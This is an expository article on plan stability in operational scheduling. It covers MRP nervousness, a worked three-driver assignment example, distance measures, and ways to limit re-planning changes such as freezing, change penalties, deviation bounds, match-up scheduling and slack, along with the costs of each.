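# Plan stability and minimal-perturbation re-optimization in operational scheduling

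## Why can a small change in the data overturn a whole schedule?

Operational scheduling means deciding which people, vehicles or machines do which tasks, and when. *Robust Parallel Machine Scheduling*, by Loman, Pascual and colleagues, describes a schedule as a planned starting time for every job together with the machine that processes it. *Constraints* are rules that limit which schedules can work. For example, a machine handles only one job at a time, and some jobs cannot begin until others have finished. A plan that breaks no constraints is *feasible*. The *objective* is the score an organization uses to choose among feasible plans, such as total cost or total hours. The *optimal plan* is the feasible plan with the best score, and the *optimality gap* of any other plan is the percentage by which its score is worse.

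Organizations usually plan on a *rolling horizon*, which means they plan several periods ahead, carry out the first, and then plan again with new data. Inderfurth (2024), in *Analytical Planning Stability Research*, traces the new data to the extra period added each time, errors in the last forecast, and updated estimates of demand. When these data arrive, a plan is already in force, called the *incumbent plan*, and people may have begun to act on it. An optimizer that solves the new problem from scratch does not take the incumbent plan into account. *Automatic Generation of Combinatorial Reoptimisation Problem Specifications* (2025) points out that the new solution may differ considerably from the old one if the model does not penalize changes.

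*Plan stability* is the degree to which a revised plan keeps the decisions of the earlier plan. The opposite fault, *nervousness*, is a planning system's tendency to make large or frequent plan changes in response to small changes in data. In *Optimization and Persistence*, Brown, Dell and Wood (1997) wrote that optimization has a "well-deserved reputation" for turning small input changes into drastically different solutions. They added that the earlier plan, or a slight variation of it, may still be nearly optimal on the new data.

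### Three drivers and three routes

A delivery firm has drivers A, B and C and must send one of them down each of routes 1, 2 and 3. Their driving times, in hours, differ:

| Driver | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10.2 | 12 |
| B | 10.5 | 10 | 10.2 |
| C | 10.2 | 12 | 10 |

The objective is to minimize total hours. Each driver must take one route and each route must get one driver, which leaves six feasible plans. Roadworks then raise driver A's time on route 1 from 10 hours to 11, and nothing else changes.

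| Plan | Hours before | Hours after | Drivers who move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1-B2-C3 (incumbent) | 30.0 | 31.0 | 0 |
| A2-B1-C3 | 30.7 | 30.7 | 2 |
| A2-B3-C1 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 3 |
| A1-B3-C2 | 32.2 | 33.2 | 2 |
| A3-B2-C1 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 2 |
| A3-B1-C2 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 3 |

The old plan now takes a total of 31 hours. The new optimum takes 30.6 hours and gives all three drivers new routes, although B's and C's own driving times have not changed. If only A and B swap routes, the total is 30.7 hours, six minutes more than the optimum, and C keeps the same route. An optimizer that minimizes only total hours will still return the plan that changes all three routes.

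The old plan remains optimal as long as A's time on route 1 is below 10.6 hours. Above that threshold, every assignment in the optimal plan changes. Estimates of 10.59 and 10.61 hours therefore lead to completely different plans, even though they differ by little more than a minute. The best attainable total is 30.59 hours with the first estimate and 30.60 with the second.

### Corner points and near-ties

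Many scheduling models are *linear programs*, in which the objective and the constraints are weighted sums of the decision variables. With two variables, the feasible plans fill a polygon, and plans score better the further they lie in a direction set by the objective. Gurobi's *Instability and the Geometry of Optimization Problems*, part of the documentation for a commercial optimizer, explains that a bounded linear program always has an optimal solution at a corner. If the direction tilts slightly, the same corner usually stays best, but if it tilts past a right angle to an edge, the best plan jumps to the other end of that edge. The driver problem also becomes a linear program if drivers may take fractions of routes. Its corners are exactly the six plans in the table, and the roadworks tilt the objective enough to move the best plan from one corner to another.

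This matters more when corners with nearly equal objective values are far apart. Gurobi illustrates this with two experiments. In the first, the feasible region is a near-circle with about a million sides, so every corner has close neighbours. The computed answers stayed within about two millionths of the true ones for a series of random objectives. In the second, the region is a triangle roughly 100,000 times as wide as it is high, and random perturbations of around a millionth moved the answer to a very distant corner.

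Near-ties are common. In Gurobi's staffing example, cost depends mainly on how many people work on a given day and hardly at all on which people, so many rosters score the same or almost the same. The simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, may then return either end of a tied edge, and changing a solver setting may make it switch ends even if the data stay the same. Whole-number plans also crowd together because there are so many of them. The number of possible plans grows from six with three drivers and three routes to 3,628,800 with ten of each, and all their totals have to fit within a range of perhaps a few dozen hours. Plans are less crowded near the optimum than in the middle of the range, but in a problem of realistic size one would usually expect some quite different plan to be within a fraction of a percent of the best.

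The same documentation states that for most practical problems a small perturbation of the input produces only a small perturbation of the answer. This probably doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues, because the changes they had in mind are much larger. Gurobi's discussion starts from rounding error (a computer stores 0.1 with an error of about 10^-17), while Brown and colleagues meant the modest changes that planners make to their data between runs. A ten percent revision to one driving time, which a dispatcher would consider modest, is enormous compared with rounding error.

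Gima, Kumabe and Yoshida (2025), in *Courcelle's Theorem for Lipschitz Continuity*, measure an algorithm's instability by its *Lipschitz constant*, the largest possible ratio of the weighted change in the solution to the total change in the input weights. They report that for most problems, neither exact nor deterministic algorithms can have a small constant. Their simplest case shows why. The exact method builds a solution by repeatedly comparing two candidates and keeping the heavier, so when the two weigh nearly the same, a tiny change in the data can reverse the choice. Gima and colleagues instead choose at random, favouring the heavier candidate. This makes the constant far smaller but gives up a small, chosen fraction of the best score.

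This bargain holds for networks with a suitably simple structure, but not for all problems. Gima and colleagues also prove that for one general problem, any algorithm guaranteed to come close enough to the optimum has a Lipschitz constant that grows as a power of the problem's size. In *Lipschitz Continuous Algorithms for Graph Problems*, Kumabe and Yoshida (2022) found that no algorithm is Lipschitz continuous if every changed element counts equally, as it would for a dispatcher counting altered assignments. But these results concern algorithms that are not given the existing plan. Planners who have one can include a penalty or limit on plan changes in their model.

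### How a change spreads through a factory's orders

The word "nervousness" comes from manufacturing, where it was applied to software with much simpler arithmetic than a linear program. This software, called *material requirements planning* (MRP), works backwards from finished products to parts. Gershwin's MIT lecture notes, *Material Requirements Planning* (2006), describe the steps. The software starts with the master schedule, which states how many finished products the factory must deliver each week, and subtracts the stock on hand. It rounds the remainder up to full lots, because every production run or purchase order has a fixed cost. Then it moves each order earlier by the time needed to make or deliver the item. For example, a factory that has 30 units and needs 15 in week 1 and 20 in week 2 will be 5 short in week 2. With lots of 75 and a lead time of one week, the software plans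 an order for 75 in week 1. It then uses the bill of materials, a tree that lists every product's components, to calculate the parts needed for that order, and repeats the same steps at each lower level.

*Sources and Propagation of Schedule Volatility in an MRP System* (Greenwood, 2001) quotes an early use of the term "nervousness" from Steele's 1975 article on the nervous MRP system. Steele meant "excessive changes to low-level requirements" when the master schedule had seen no major change. Greenwood illustrates this with a product that sells two pieces a week. Each piece contains one assembly, made in lots of five. Each assembly contains one subassembly, made in lots of twelve, and each subassembly contains one purchased part. The customer then moves one piece, half a week's demand, from week 5 to week 4. Two lots of assemblies had exactly covered the ten pieces due up to week 4, so the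 eleventh piece requires a third lot a week early. That lot needs more subassemblies than the first twelve can supply, so the factory must also bring forward a second lot of twelve, along with its supplier order for twelve parts, enough for six weeks' demand.

A different lot rule combines all the needs that fall within a fixed span of weeks, and it can mislead a supplier badly. In Greenwood's example, a factory needs 100 pieces of a part in week 5, 225 in week 8 and 195 in week 10. Under a seven-week rule, the supplier sees one order for 520 in week 5. Then the factory scraps a few pieces and needs 5 right away. The seven-week span now begins in week 1, and the supplier sees an immediate order for 105. It ships the 75 it has in stock and disrupts its own production to make the other 30. Once the 75 arrive, the next schedule shows no need for those 30 until week 5.

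Ordering in lots prevents many small schedule changes but makes the remaining changes larger. Greenwood could measure this effect at Hamilton Sundstrand, an American aerospace manufacturer, because the company kept its weekly schedule for purchased parts from both before and after the final lot rule. Over fifteen weekly schedules for 2,020 parts, the version without lots had 0.76 changes per part per week, averaging six weeks of demand. The version that suppliers received had 0.46 changes per part per week, averaging 21 weeks of demand.

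The figure of 21 weeks is unreliable because a few parts with huge changes pull it up and the estimates of weekly demand were poor. For half the parts, the average change was six weeks or less. The ratio between the two versions for each part is more reliable because the demand estimate cancels out. This ratio was about 1 for parts with weekly lots, 3 or 4 for eight-week lots and about 5 for seventeen-week lots. The company had at first suspected manual changes to orders, but retraining staff and tracking what they altered had no noticeable effect. It found that the weekend run of the MRP software made many more changes than people did during the week.

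Optimization cannot fully explain nervousness, because MRP with fixed lot rules does not optimize anything. But like the driver problem, it has a threshold, since ten assemblies are enough for ten pieces but not for eleven. Inderfurth's survey of the mathematical work supports this reading. With very small or very large lots, an order planned for the next period nearly always goes ahead as planned. Stability is lowest when a lot covers between one and two periods of demand, falling to 57 percent of its maximum if demand varies strongly and to 87 percent if it varies little.

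Optimizing the lot sizes does not remove this instability. The Wagner-Whitin method computes the lowest-cost series of lots for a given forecast, but *Less Nervous MRP Systems* reports that industry made little use of it, often citing the extreme sensitivity of its solutions to revised forecasts. Schedules can also change when the forecast is correct. *A Comparison of Strategies to Dampen Nervousness in MRP Systems* examines nervousness that arises only because the planning horizon rolls forward and the lot-sizing decisions shift with it. Gershwin recommends freezing the early part of the schedule, and then asks what the factory gives up by doing so.

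### Measuring the cost of stability

Loman and colleagues distinguish *quality robustness*, where disturbances leave a schedule's score intact, from *solution robustness*, where they leave the schedule itself intact. A project may still finish by its deadline although half its jobs have slipped, but those delays matter if each job depends on a crew whose shift ends at a fixed hour. The same distinction applies to re-planning. In the driver example, re-optimization keeps the score within 2 percent of its old value but keeps none of the assignments. Inderfurth accordingly treats planning stability as a third criterion beside cost and service, and one that is much harder than service to value in money.

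The *cost of stability* is the percentage by which the stabler plan is worse than the plan that unrestricted re-optimization would give on the same new data, with the cost of changes left out:

cost of stability = (score of stabler plan − score of re-optimized plan) / score of re-optimized plan

The formula applies to an objective, such as hours or cost, where lower is better. For the firm with three drivers, keeping the old plan gives up 0.4 / 30.6, or 1.3 percent, and swapping A and B gives up 0.1 / 30.6, or 0.3 percent. The formula leaves out the cost of changes because it is meant to show what the organization gives up. Whether avoiding the changes is worth that much is a separate judgement.

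The loss from keeping the old routes should be measured against the best plan for the new conditions. Managers remember the 30-hour figure from before the disruption, but that plan is no longer possible. Compared with it, keeping the old routes seems to add 3.3 percent to the hours, and most of that comes from the roadworks, which no choice of plan could have avoided. The same comparison can also hide a loss. If there were no roadworks and C instead found a short cut that reduced route 1 to 9.5 hours, the old plan would still take 30 hours and seem to have lost nothing, even though A2-B3-C1 would now take 29.9. *Optimization and Reoptimization in Scheduling Problems* (2015) uses the sounder baseline in its model, which measures a revised solution by how close it comes to the optimum of the new problem and counts the transition cost separately.

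An organization that keeps a more stable plan deliberately accepts a lower score. This may be a precedent for *mild optimization*, which means deliberately stopping short of the highest attainable score to limit harm from errors in the objective. The size of the losses that organizations accept may reflect a general tolerance for mild optimization, or it may only reflect that changing a published plan has costs the objective left out.

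## How can an optimizer be made to change less?

A dispatcher with three drivers can see at a glance how much a new plan would disturb, but for thousands of decisions, planners need to give the optimizer a numerical distance between the new plan and the incumbent plan. They can choose from several distances, and the choice matters because a revision that is small by one measure may be large by another.

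### Measures of change

The simplest measure counts altered assignments. Optimization models usually represent a yes-or-no decision by a variable that equals 1 or 0, so x_A1 = 1 means that driver A takes route 1. The *Hamming distance* between two plans is the number of variables whose values differ:

distance(x, x_old) = Σ |x_i − x_old,i|

Moving one driver changes two variables, because one assignment switches off and another switches on. The swap between A and B moves two drivers, so its distance is 4, and the full reshuffle moves three, so its distance is 6. A limit of "three changes" therefore rules out both plans, although a dispatcher could read it as allowing three drivers to move.

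Research on automated planning in AI uses a measure closely related to the Hamming distance, the *action-set difference*, which counts the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) takes it from earlier work by Fox, Gerevini, Long and Serina. For the drivers, both measures give the same numbers. But unless each action's description includes its time, the action-set difference ignores order, so two plans that contain the same actions in opposite orders have a difference of zero.

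In a factory, the times usually matter most. Rener, Salassa and T'kindt (2025), in *Single machine rescheduling for new orders*, measure how far each job's completion time shifts from the old schedule to the new one, then use either the sum of these shifts or the largest. Finishing early counts as much as finishing late, because deliveries and material supplies may depend on the original time. According to Goren, Sabuncuoglu and Koc (2011), in *Optimization of Schedule Stability and Efficiency Under Processing Time Variability*, the sum of absolute shifts is the most common measure of schedule stability. Some researchers square the shifts instead, which makes one long delay count for more than several short ones. *One machine rescheduling heuristics with efficiency and stability as criteria* (1993) used shifts in starting times and differences in job sequence. A simple way to measure sequence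 difference is to count the pairs of jobs whose order has reversed.

An example from Rener and colleagues shows how these measures can conflict. A machine has an eight-hour job that should finish at hour 8 and a two-hour job that should finish at hour 10. New orders then occupy the machine until hour 10, and the planner must decide which of the two old jobs to run first.

| Revision | Long job finishes | Short job finishes | Total shift | Largest shift | Pairs out of order |
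|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old order | 18 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Short job first | 20 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 1 |

Reversing the order changes the schedule less as measured by total shift, but more as measured by largest shift or sequence. The action-set difference is zero for both options. Rener and colleagues prove more generally that if the cost limit allows the old order, a planner minimizing the largest shift never needs to reorder the old jobs, while one minimizing the total shift may have to.

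Time-based measures can also improve when a machine sits idle. In another of their examples, three old jobs should finish at hours 6, 7 and 8, but the optimal schedule with a new job added finishes them at hours 9, 2 and 3. The shifts are 3, 5 and 5 hours. If the machine stands idle for an hour after the new job, all three shifts become 4 hours, so both the total and the maximum fall. The idle hour delays all three old jobs, but it brings two of them closer to when other people expected them to finish.

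Changes to tomorrow's plan usually disturb more than changes to next month's, and a weighted distance can take this into account:

distance(x, x_old) = Σ_t w_t × (number of changes in period t), with smaller weights w_t for later periods

Changes to a plan can be weighted by how soon they occur. Suppose one revision moves a single delivery tomorrow and another moves three deliveries next month. By a plain count, the first revision is the smaller change. With a weight of 1 for tomorrow and 0.2 for next month, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.6, so the second is smaller. The most extreme weighting counts only changes to the first step. Tewari reports such a figure from one set of tests by Fox and colleagues, in which adjusting the existing plan changed 8.9 percent of its first-step actions and planning from scratch changed 66.0 percent.

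The modeler must also decide what counts as a change. Kotas, Pham and Koellmann (2020), in *Optimal minimal-perturbation university timetabling with faculty preferences*, reassign teachers after a department cancels or adds classes shortly before term. Their model penalizes giving a teacher a different course, but not a different section of the same course. In one simulation, a full-time teacher moves from a 14:40 section to an 8:10 section with no penalty. The model has a separate term for preferred teaching times, but the simulations assume that every teacher likes all times equally.

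Which changes matter may also depend on the date. Phillips, Walker and colleagues report in *Integer Programming for Minimal Perturbation Problems in University Course Timetabling* that planners at the University of Auckland can move a lecture to another room fairly freely before the timetable is published, but avoid changing its time because they have agreed the times with the faculties. Once students begin to enrol, changing the room can be disruptive too.

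### Frozen horizon

The bluntest way to get a stabler plan is to forbid changes to part of it. A *frozen horizon* of F periods adds one constraint for every decision in those periods:

x_t = x_old,t for all t ≤ F

Any re-planning partway through a schedule already contains a constraint of this kind. *Learning to recover* (Abdellaoui, Benabbou and colleagues, 2026) re-plans log trucks for a Canadian forestry company after road closures and breakdowns. It fixes every decision up to the disruption because the trucks have already made those trips. A frozen horizon extends the same constraint to future trips that the company could still change.

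Freezing is simple to explain and makes the problem smaller, but it doesn't account for what each frozen decision costs. Suppose the delivery firm freezes one of its three drivers. If it freezes driver C on route 3, two plans remain, and the optimizer picks the swap between A and B, at a cost of stability of 0.3 percent. If it freezes B on route 2 instead, the best remaining plan is the old one, at 1.3 percent.

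A freeze is also all or nothing, so the optimizer may completely rearrange the first day after it ends. If the disruption affects the frozen part, there may be no feasible plan, since a broken-down truck cannot make its frozen trip. Someone then has to override the freeze by hand. The next section covers what freezing has cost in production planning.

Planners can also choose which operations to freeze based on how disturbances affect them, rather than by date. Zheng, Li and Li (2026), in *Bayesian dynamic scheduling of multipurpose batch processes under incomplete look-ahead information*, do this for chemical plants whose equipment makes different products in turn. Their method estimates how likely the disturbances seen so far are to disrupt each planned operation. The plant keeps its schedule until the share of affected operations passes a threshold. The method then fixes the start times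 of the operations that can still go ahead and re-optimizes the rest.

### Change penalty

A *change penalty* permits every change but charges for it. The optimizer solves

min cost(x) + λ · distance(x, x_old)

where λ is the price of one unit of change, in the same units as the cost. For the drivers, let λ be a number of hours per moved driver. The old plan then scores 31.0, the swap 30.7 + 2λ, and the full reshuffle 30.6 + 3λ.

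| Plan | Drivers who move | Score at λ = 0.05 | Score at λ = 0.12 | Score at λ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1-B2-C3 (incumbent) | 0 | 31.00 | 31.00 | 31.00 |
| A2-B1-C3 | 2 | 30.80 | 30.94 | 31.10 |
| A2-B3-C1 | 3 | 30.75 | 30.96 | 31.20 |

The full reshuffle is best when λ is below 0.10 hours (six minutes) per driver. The swap is best between 0.10 and 0.15, and above 0.15 the firm keeps the old plan.

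The penalty raises the threshold that made the schedule unstable but does not remove it. With λ at 0.12, the old plan stays the best until A's time on route 1 passes 10.94 hours instead of 10.6, and the new plan then swaps two drivers instead of reassigning all three.

One might expect the distance term to make the problem harder to solve, particularly if it squares the deviations. For 0-1 variables it does not, as Martinez, Sánchez-Beato and colleagues (2026), in *A Variational Quantum Algorithm for Multi-Skill Project Scheduling*, show. Take one variable x with old value a and expand the square:

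(x − a)² = x² − 2ax + a²

Since x is 0 or 1, x² equals x. The term a² is a constant that does not affect which plan is best, so it can go. What is left is

(1 − 2a) · x

which is linear. If the old plan did not use the assignment, a is 0 and using it now adds 1. If the old plan did use it, a is 1 and keeping it subtracts 1. This matters to Martinez and colleagues because they designed their staff-scheduling model for quantum computers, where every product of two variables complicates the problem, and the stability term adds none.

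The delivery firm's dispatcher can therefore apply the penalty by editing the table of driving times. Moving a driver changes two variables, so the penalty on each is half of λ. With λ at 0.12, the dispatcher subtracts 0.06 hours from the times for the three old assignments, adds 0.06 to the other six, and solves the same kind of assignment problem as before.

When a decision is a quantity rather than a yes or no, penalizing the absolute change |d| requires an extra variable T and two constraints, T ≥ d and T ≥ −d. Because the objective penalizes T, the solver makes T as small as the constraints allow, which is |d|. Kotas and colleagues apply this method to the number of sections of each course that a teacher gains or loses. Their test case, with 57 sections and 22 teachers, had 9,350 variables and 39,238 constraints, and an ordinary solver took about two seconds.

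The penalty can also skip good compromises. Suppose the swap took 30.75 hours, three minutes more than it does. It would then beat the reshuffle only if λ were above 0.15, and beat the old plan only if λ were below 0.125. No λ satisfies both, so as λ rose, the optimizer would jump from three moved drivers to none. A dispatcher who tried every λ would never find the swap, which moves two drivers at a cost of stability of 0.5 percent.

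### Deviation bound

A *deviation bound* finds such plans, because it limits the changes directly:

min cost(x) subject to distance(x, x_old) ≤ k

For 0-1 variables this constraint is also linear. It limits the number of old assignments that the new plan drops plus the number of new ones that it adds. In optimization it is called a local branching constraint, after Fischetti and Lodi (2003). *Local branching* used it to improve a solution by searching only among its neighbours, with stability as a by-product.

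As k increases, the best attainable cost falls in steps. For the drivers, any k from 0 to 3 allows only the old plan, at 31.0 hours, because even a swap changes four variables. A k of 4 or 5 allows the swap, and from 6 upwards the optimizer returns the full reshuffle. Most values of k therefore give the same plan as the value below them, and in a large problem it may take many solver runs to find the values where the plan changes.

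If the disruption has made the old plan impossible, a small k may leave no feasible plan at all. The smallest k that works is

k_min = min distance(x, x_old) over all plans x that are feasible under the new data

Abdellaoui and colleagues compute the smallest feasible k exactly, in a separate run that ignores costs. This run takes seconds, while a single run that minimizes cost under a given k takes minutes. The exact value matters because a run with k set too low finds no plan, and a search that starts too high misses the most stable plans without warning.

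Plans that make only k_min changes can differ in quality. Suppose the roadworks closed route 1 to driver A. At least two drivers would then have to move, so k_min would be 4. Both the familiar swap, at 30.7 hours, and A3-B2-C1, at 32.2 hours, make four changes. An optimizer that only minimizes changes may return either, and the second is 5.2 percent worse than the best plan. *Weighted iterated local branching* (2022) points out this limitation of the Hamming distance, which gives no guidance on the quality of equally distant solutions. Solving again for the lowest cost with k set to k_min fixes the problem, and Abdellaoui and colleagues do this to get the first plan they offer.

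At the other end, they stop the search when k equals the number of truck movements in the old plan. They argue that beyond this point the new plan would bear no resemblance to the schedule people had organized their day around. But a replaced movement counts twice, once as a removal and once as an addition, so a plan reaches this cap after replacing only half the old movements. For the three drivers the cap would be 3, which rules out every alternative. A planner who measured losses against the best plan under the cap could therefore underestimate how much is lost by keeping the plan stable.

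The choice of distance also affects how hard the problem is to solve. One example is a single machine on which the planner wants to minimize the worst lateness after new orders arrive. According to results that Rener and colleagues collect, a fast algorithm exists if the planner limits the largest shift of any old job. If the planner limits the total shift instead, the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

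Even if each revision is limited to a few changes, the changes can add up over many revisions. A planner who re-plans every day and allows ten changes each time may have changed the plan in fifty places after five days. Zheng and colleagues account for this by measuring nervousness as a running sum of the differences between each plan and the one before it.

### The minimal-perturbation problem

Researchers in constraint satisfaction reached the same question from another direction. A *constraint satisfaction problem* asks for values that break no constraints, without any score to rank the solutions that qualify. Phillips and colleagues credit El Sakkout, Richards and Wallace (1998) with the first comprehensive treatment of how to revise such a solution. As *Automated Conversion of Static to Dynamic Scheduler via Natural Language* (2024) sets out, the *minimal-perturbation problem* has five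 parts:

(Θ, α, C_del, C_add, δ)

Θ is the original problem, α its existing solution, C_del the constraints that no longer apply, C_add the new ones, and δ a function that measures the distance between two complete solutions. The task is to find a solution that satisfies the changed constraints and has the smallest δ from α. In the original version, closeness to the old solution is the only objective. That makes sense if any timetable without clashes is good enough, but the problem includes no measure of timetable quality, so the method cannot show how much quality is lost by staying close to the old solution. *Automated Conversion of Static to Dynamic Scheduler via Natural Language* instead sets a hard limit on the distance, as in the deviation bound.

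Barták, Müller and Rudová addressed the problem in university timetabling in *A New Approach to Modeling and Solving Minimal Perturbation Problems* (2004). They objected that the usual constraint methods require a complete description of the problem before the search starts, while real problems change as people work on them. Their search works with timetables in which some classes have not yet been placed.

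Phillips and colleagues also treat a broken constraint as an unassigned class. If a course attracts more students than its room can legally hold, the program removes the lecture from the room and looks for another. It starts with a small neighbourhood around the problem, such as lectures of similar size within an hour of the original time, and keeps everything outside it fixed. It then calculates the largest number of lectures that fit. If that number hasn't increased, the program widens the neighbourhood and tries again. Once one more lecture fits, it solves the neighbourhood a second time to place that many lectures with the least disruption. It repeats this process until every lecture is placed.

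The advantage over moving lectures by hand is that an exact solver can prove that a neighbourhood is too small, so the program widens it only when necessary. But the program repairs one problem at a time, and making the fewest changes in each repair may not give the fewest changes to the whole timetable. Kotas and colleagues chose an explicit penalty partly for this reason, since their model covers the entire department at once and guarantees an optimal answer. Phillips and colleagues gain speed by making separate repairs, because a model of every lecture, time and room at a large university could have millions of variables.

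### A limit on cost, then the fewest changes

A planner can also reverse the roles of cost and change. The optimizer first finds the lowest cost z* without regard to the old plan, and then solves

min distance(x, x_old) subject to cost(x) ≤ (1 + ε) · z*

where ε is the loss that the organization is willing to accept. For the drivers, z* is 30.6 hours. An ε of 1 percent allows 30.9 hours, which is enough for the swap. An ε of 1.5 percent allows 31.06 hours, and the firm keeps the old plan.

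Zheng and colleagues use this method with ε at zero. Their program first minimizes total cost, then finds the schedules with that cost that keep the most old batch starts, and finally minimizes lateness among these. In their chemical plants, many schedules share the lowest cost, so the program can keep old batch starts without raising the cost. The same would hold for the staff rosters of the previous section, where the cost hardly depends on which people work. The method does not help with the three drivers, because only one plan takes the minimum 30.6 hours.

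Goren and colleagues apply the limit when they draw up the original schedule. The planner sets the latest acceptable *makespan*, the time at which the last job finishes, and the optimizer then searches for the schedule whose completion times are likely to vary least. They call this "in a sense, dual" to the usual practice of finding an efficient schedule first and then sacrificing some efficiency for stability. With their method, the planner decides in advance how much efficiency to give up.

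This is the only one of the six methods that directly limits the loss from keeping a plan stable, which cannot exceed ε. To guarantee that limit, it has to solve the unrestricted problem first, which may take too long when trucks are waiting. It also uses the allowance without weighing the extra loss against the number of changes avoided. With an ε of 1.5 percent, the delivery firm loses 0.3 hours more than it would with the swap, to spare two drivers a new route. At a larger firm, the same rule might use the last half percent of the allowance to avoid changing a single assignment out of a thousand.

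### Match-up scheduling

*Match-up scheduling* keeps the later part of the old plan and rearranges the part just after the disruption. Bean, Birge and colleagues (1991), in *Matchup Scheduling with Multiple Resources, Release Dates and Disruptions*, describe the strategy: follow the schedule until something goes wrong, then rebuild part of it so as to rejoin the old schedule at some future time. With M as the match-up time, the constraint is

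x_t = x_old,t for all t ≥ M

For example, a machine might be scheduled to start a job every two hours from 8:00 to 18:00, with each job taking an hour and a half and leaving a half-hour gap before the next. If the machine breaks down from 10:00 to 12:00, the 10:00 job starts two hours late. Each gap then absorbs half an hour of the delay, so the next three jobs start 1.5, 1 and 0.5 hours late. The 18:00 job starts on time, and the plan after it is unchanged.

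Before 18:00, the planner may also reorder jobs or move one to another machine instead of only delaying them. This could bring the match-up time forward. If no arrangement rejoins the original schedule by the chosen match-up time M, the planner sets a later M and tries again. A later M gives the optimizer more freedom to reduce cost, but also allows more jobs to change.

Tewari notes that the theory gives conditions under which rejoining the old schedule is optimal. They apply to schedules in which jobs have earliest start times and each extra hour of delay adds at least as large a penalty as the one before. Intuitively, the disruption also has to be temporary. Once a breakdown ends, the old schedule is as good as it was before, but if roadworks last for months, the delivery firm would return to a plan that wastes 0.4 hours every day. Match-up also puts all of its changes in the near term,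 when people have the least time to adapt. It may be the most disruptive repair available if the distance measure gives near-term changes large weights.

### Slack

The gaps in that example are *slack*, idle time that a planner builds into the schedule before anything goes wrong. If a delay reaches a job that has slack in front of it, the delay that passes through is

max(0, delay − slack)

According to Goren and colleagues, planners usually find an efficient schedule first and then insert idle time to protect it.

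The gaps make the schedule more predictable but slower. On a day with no breakdown, the six jobs finish at 19:30 with the gaps and at 17:00 without them. On the day of the breakdown, the schedule without gaps would still finish earlier, at 19:00, but every job after the first would finish two hours late. That is a total shift of ten hours, compared with five hours in the schedule with gaps.

The formula for the cost of stability does not count the half hour that the schedule with gaps loses compared with the tighter schedule. When the machine comes back at noon, five jobs remain, and re-optimizing then could not finish them before 19:30. The schedule with gaps also finishes at 19:30, so its cost of stability is zero. The half hour was lost in the gap before 10:00, and no later plan can recover it.

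Slack also protects an operation only against delays to the resource that has the slack. In an example by Zheng and colleagues, an operation needs both its machine and material from an earlier step. The machine is free one period early, so the operation can still start on time if the machine's previous batch finishes one period late. The material arrives just in time, so any delay to it delays the operation.

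Some plants cannot use slack. Goren and colleagues mention steel rolling, where a hot slab cools if it waits. Their method inserts no idle time, so every machine starts its next operation as soon as it can. The optimizer makes the schedule stable only by choosing a job order in which variable processing times and breakdowns disturb the completion times as little as possible.

### Setting λ and k

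Ideally, λ is an exchange rate. A dispatcher who would accept ten extra minutes of driving to spare one driver a new route has a λ of 0.17 hours, and in the example should keep the old plan. But few organizations seem to choose λ this way. Martinez and colleagues advise only that the weight should be low enough for the optimizer to reschedule when it has to, and high enough to prevent unnecessary changes. They left the stability term off in their experiments. Their other weights range from 0.01 for the objective to 400 for workers' capacity, so a seemingly neutral stability weight of 1 would be a hundred times the weight on the objective. Kotas and colleagues set every weight to 1 in their simulations, for simplicity. Tewari lists where a planning system could get each number it needs. Computing costs, for example, come from its logs, but the penalty for change is a "policy knob" that someone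 has to assign.

The forestry dispatchers who worked with Abdellaoui and colleagues asked for a set of plans, each with the lowest cost for its number of changes, instead of fixing k in advance. They wanted to choose according to the severity of the disruption and what they knew about conditions in the field. The program starts at k_min and increases k either by a small step or by roughly the number of changes that one truck trip involves. If the cost drops between two values of k, the program can go back and search between them. Comparing the plans also shows the dispatcher what each additional change would save.

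A single λ does not show this, and a badly set one can hide a large loss. Suppose the delivery firm sets λ at one hour per moved driver. The optimizer will keep A on route 1 until that drive takes 12.7 hours. Just before that point, the old plan takes almost 32.7 hours, 6.9 percent more than the optimum. The solver will still report an optimality gap of zero, correctly, because the old plan is the best one for the penalized objective. Its output will not show that a plan two hours shorter exists.

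How large can the hidden loss get? The penalized score of the chosen plan is never worse than that of the unrestricted optimum, and rearranging this inequality gives

loss ≤ λ × (changes in the unrestricted optimum − changes in the chosen plan)

With a λ of one hour, the loss cannot exceed three hours for three drivers, but it could reach 500 hours for 500 drivers. Tewari uses the term *lock-in* for a penalty for change so high that repairing the old plan scores better than making a new one, however much of the old plan the disruption has destroyed.

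As with the short cut on route 1, the loss is hardest to notice when the new data make a better plan possible. *Exact Lexicographic Scheduling and Approximate Rescheduling* (2018) gives a worst case. A factory has one more job than it has machines, and every job takes time p, so one machine runs two jobs and the factory finishes at 2p. Then a customer cancels a job on another machine. The paper's recovery algorithm leaves the finishing time at 2p, although moving one job to the idle machine would halve it to p. A penalty of more than p per moved job would have the same result.

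A planner can check how much stability adds to a plan's cost by solving the problem again with λ at zero and comparing the two costs. Tewari proposes such "paired audits" for estimating how much worse repaired plans are than fresh ones. If the full problem takes too long to solve, the planner can calculate a lower bound on the cost by letting the 0-1 variables take fractional values, which turns the problem into a linear program. No real plan can cost less than this bound, so stability adds at most the percentage by which the chosen plan exceeds it. Abdellaoui and colleagues compute a similar bound in a few seconds to decide when to stop searching, but theirs applies only to plans that satisfy their cap on k. An audit of how much stability adds to the cost would have to remove that cap before computing the bound.

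## What does freezing a production plan cost?

Researchers in production planning have compared stable schedules with freely revised ones since the 1970s, nearly always by simulation. A computer model of a factory re-plans every period for hundreds of periods, under one rule and then another, and adds up the costs of each. The main costs are *setup costs*, which arise each time the factory prepares a machine for a new lot, and *holding costs* for keeping stock. Some studies also count shortages or the cost of changing the schedule. Researchers freeze the master schedule because MRP derives every order for parts from it.

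### Charging for each change

One early remedy was to penalize changes to the schedule. *Less Nervous MRP Systems* (Carlson, Jucker and Kropp, 1979) added a charge to the Wagner-Whitin method for every setup that was not in the previous schedule. *A Lot-Sizing Algorithm for Reducing Nervousness in MRP Systems* (Kropp and Carlson, 1984) extended the charge to cancelled setups. *New lot-sizing formulations for less nervous production schedules* (Kazan, Nagi and Rump, 2000) added a charge for changing the size of a scheduled lot.

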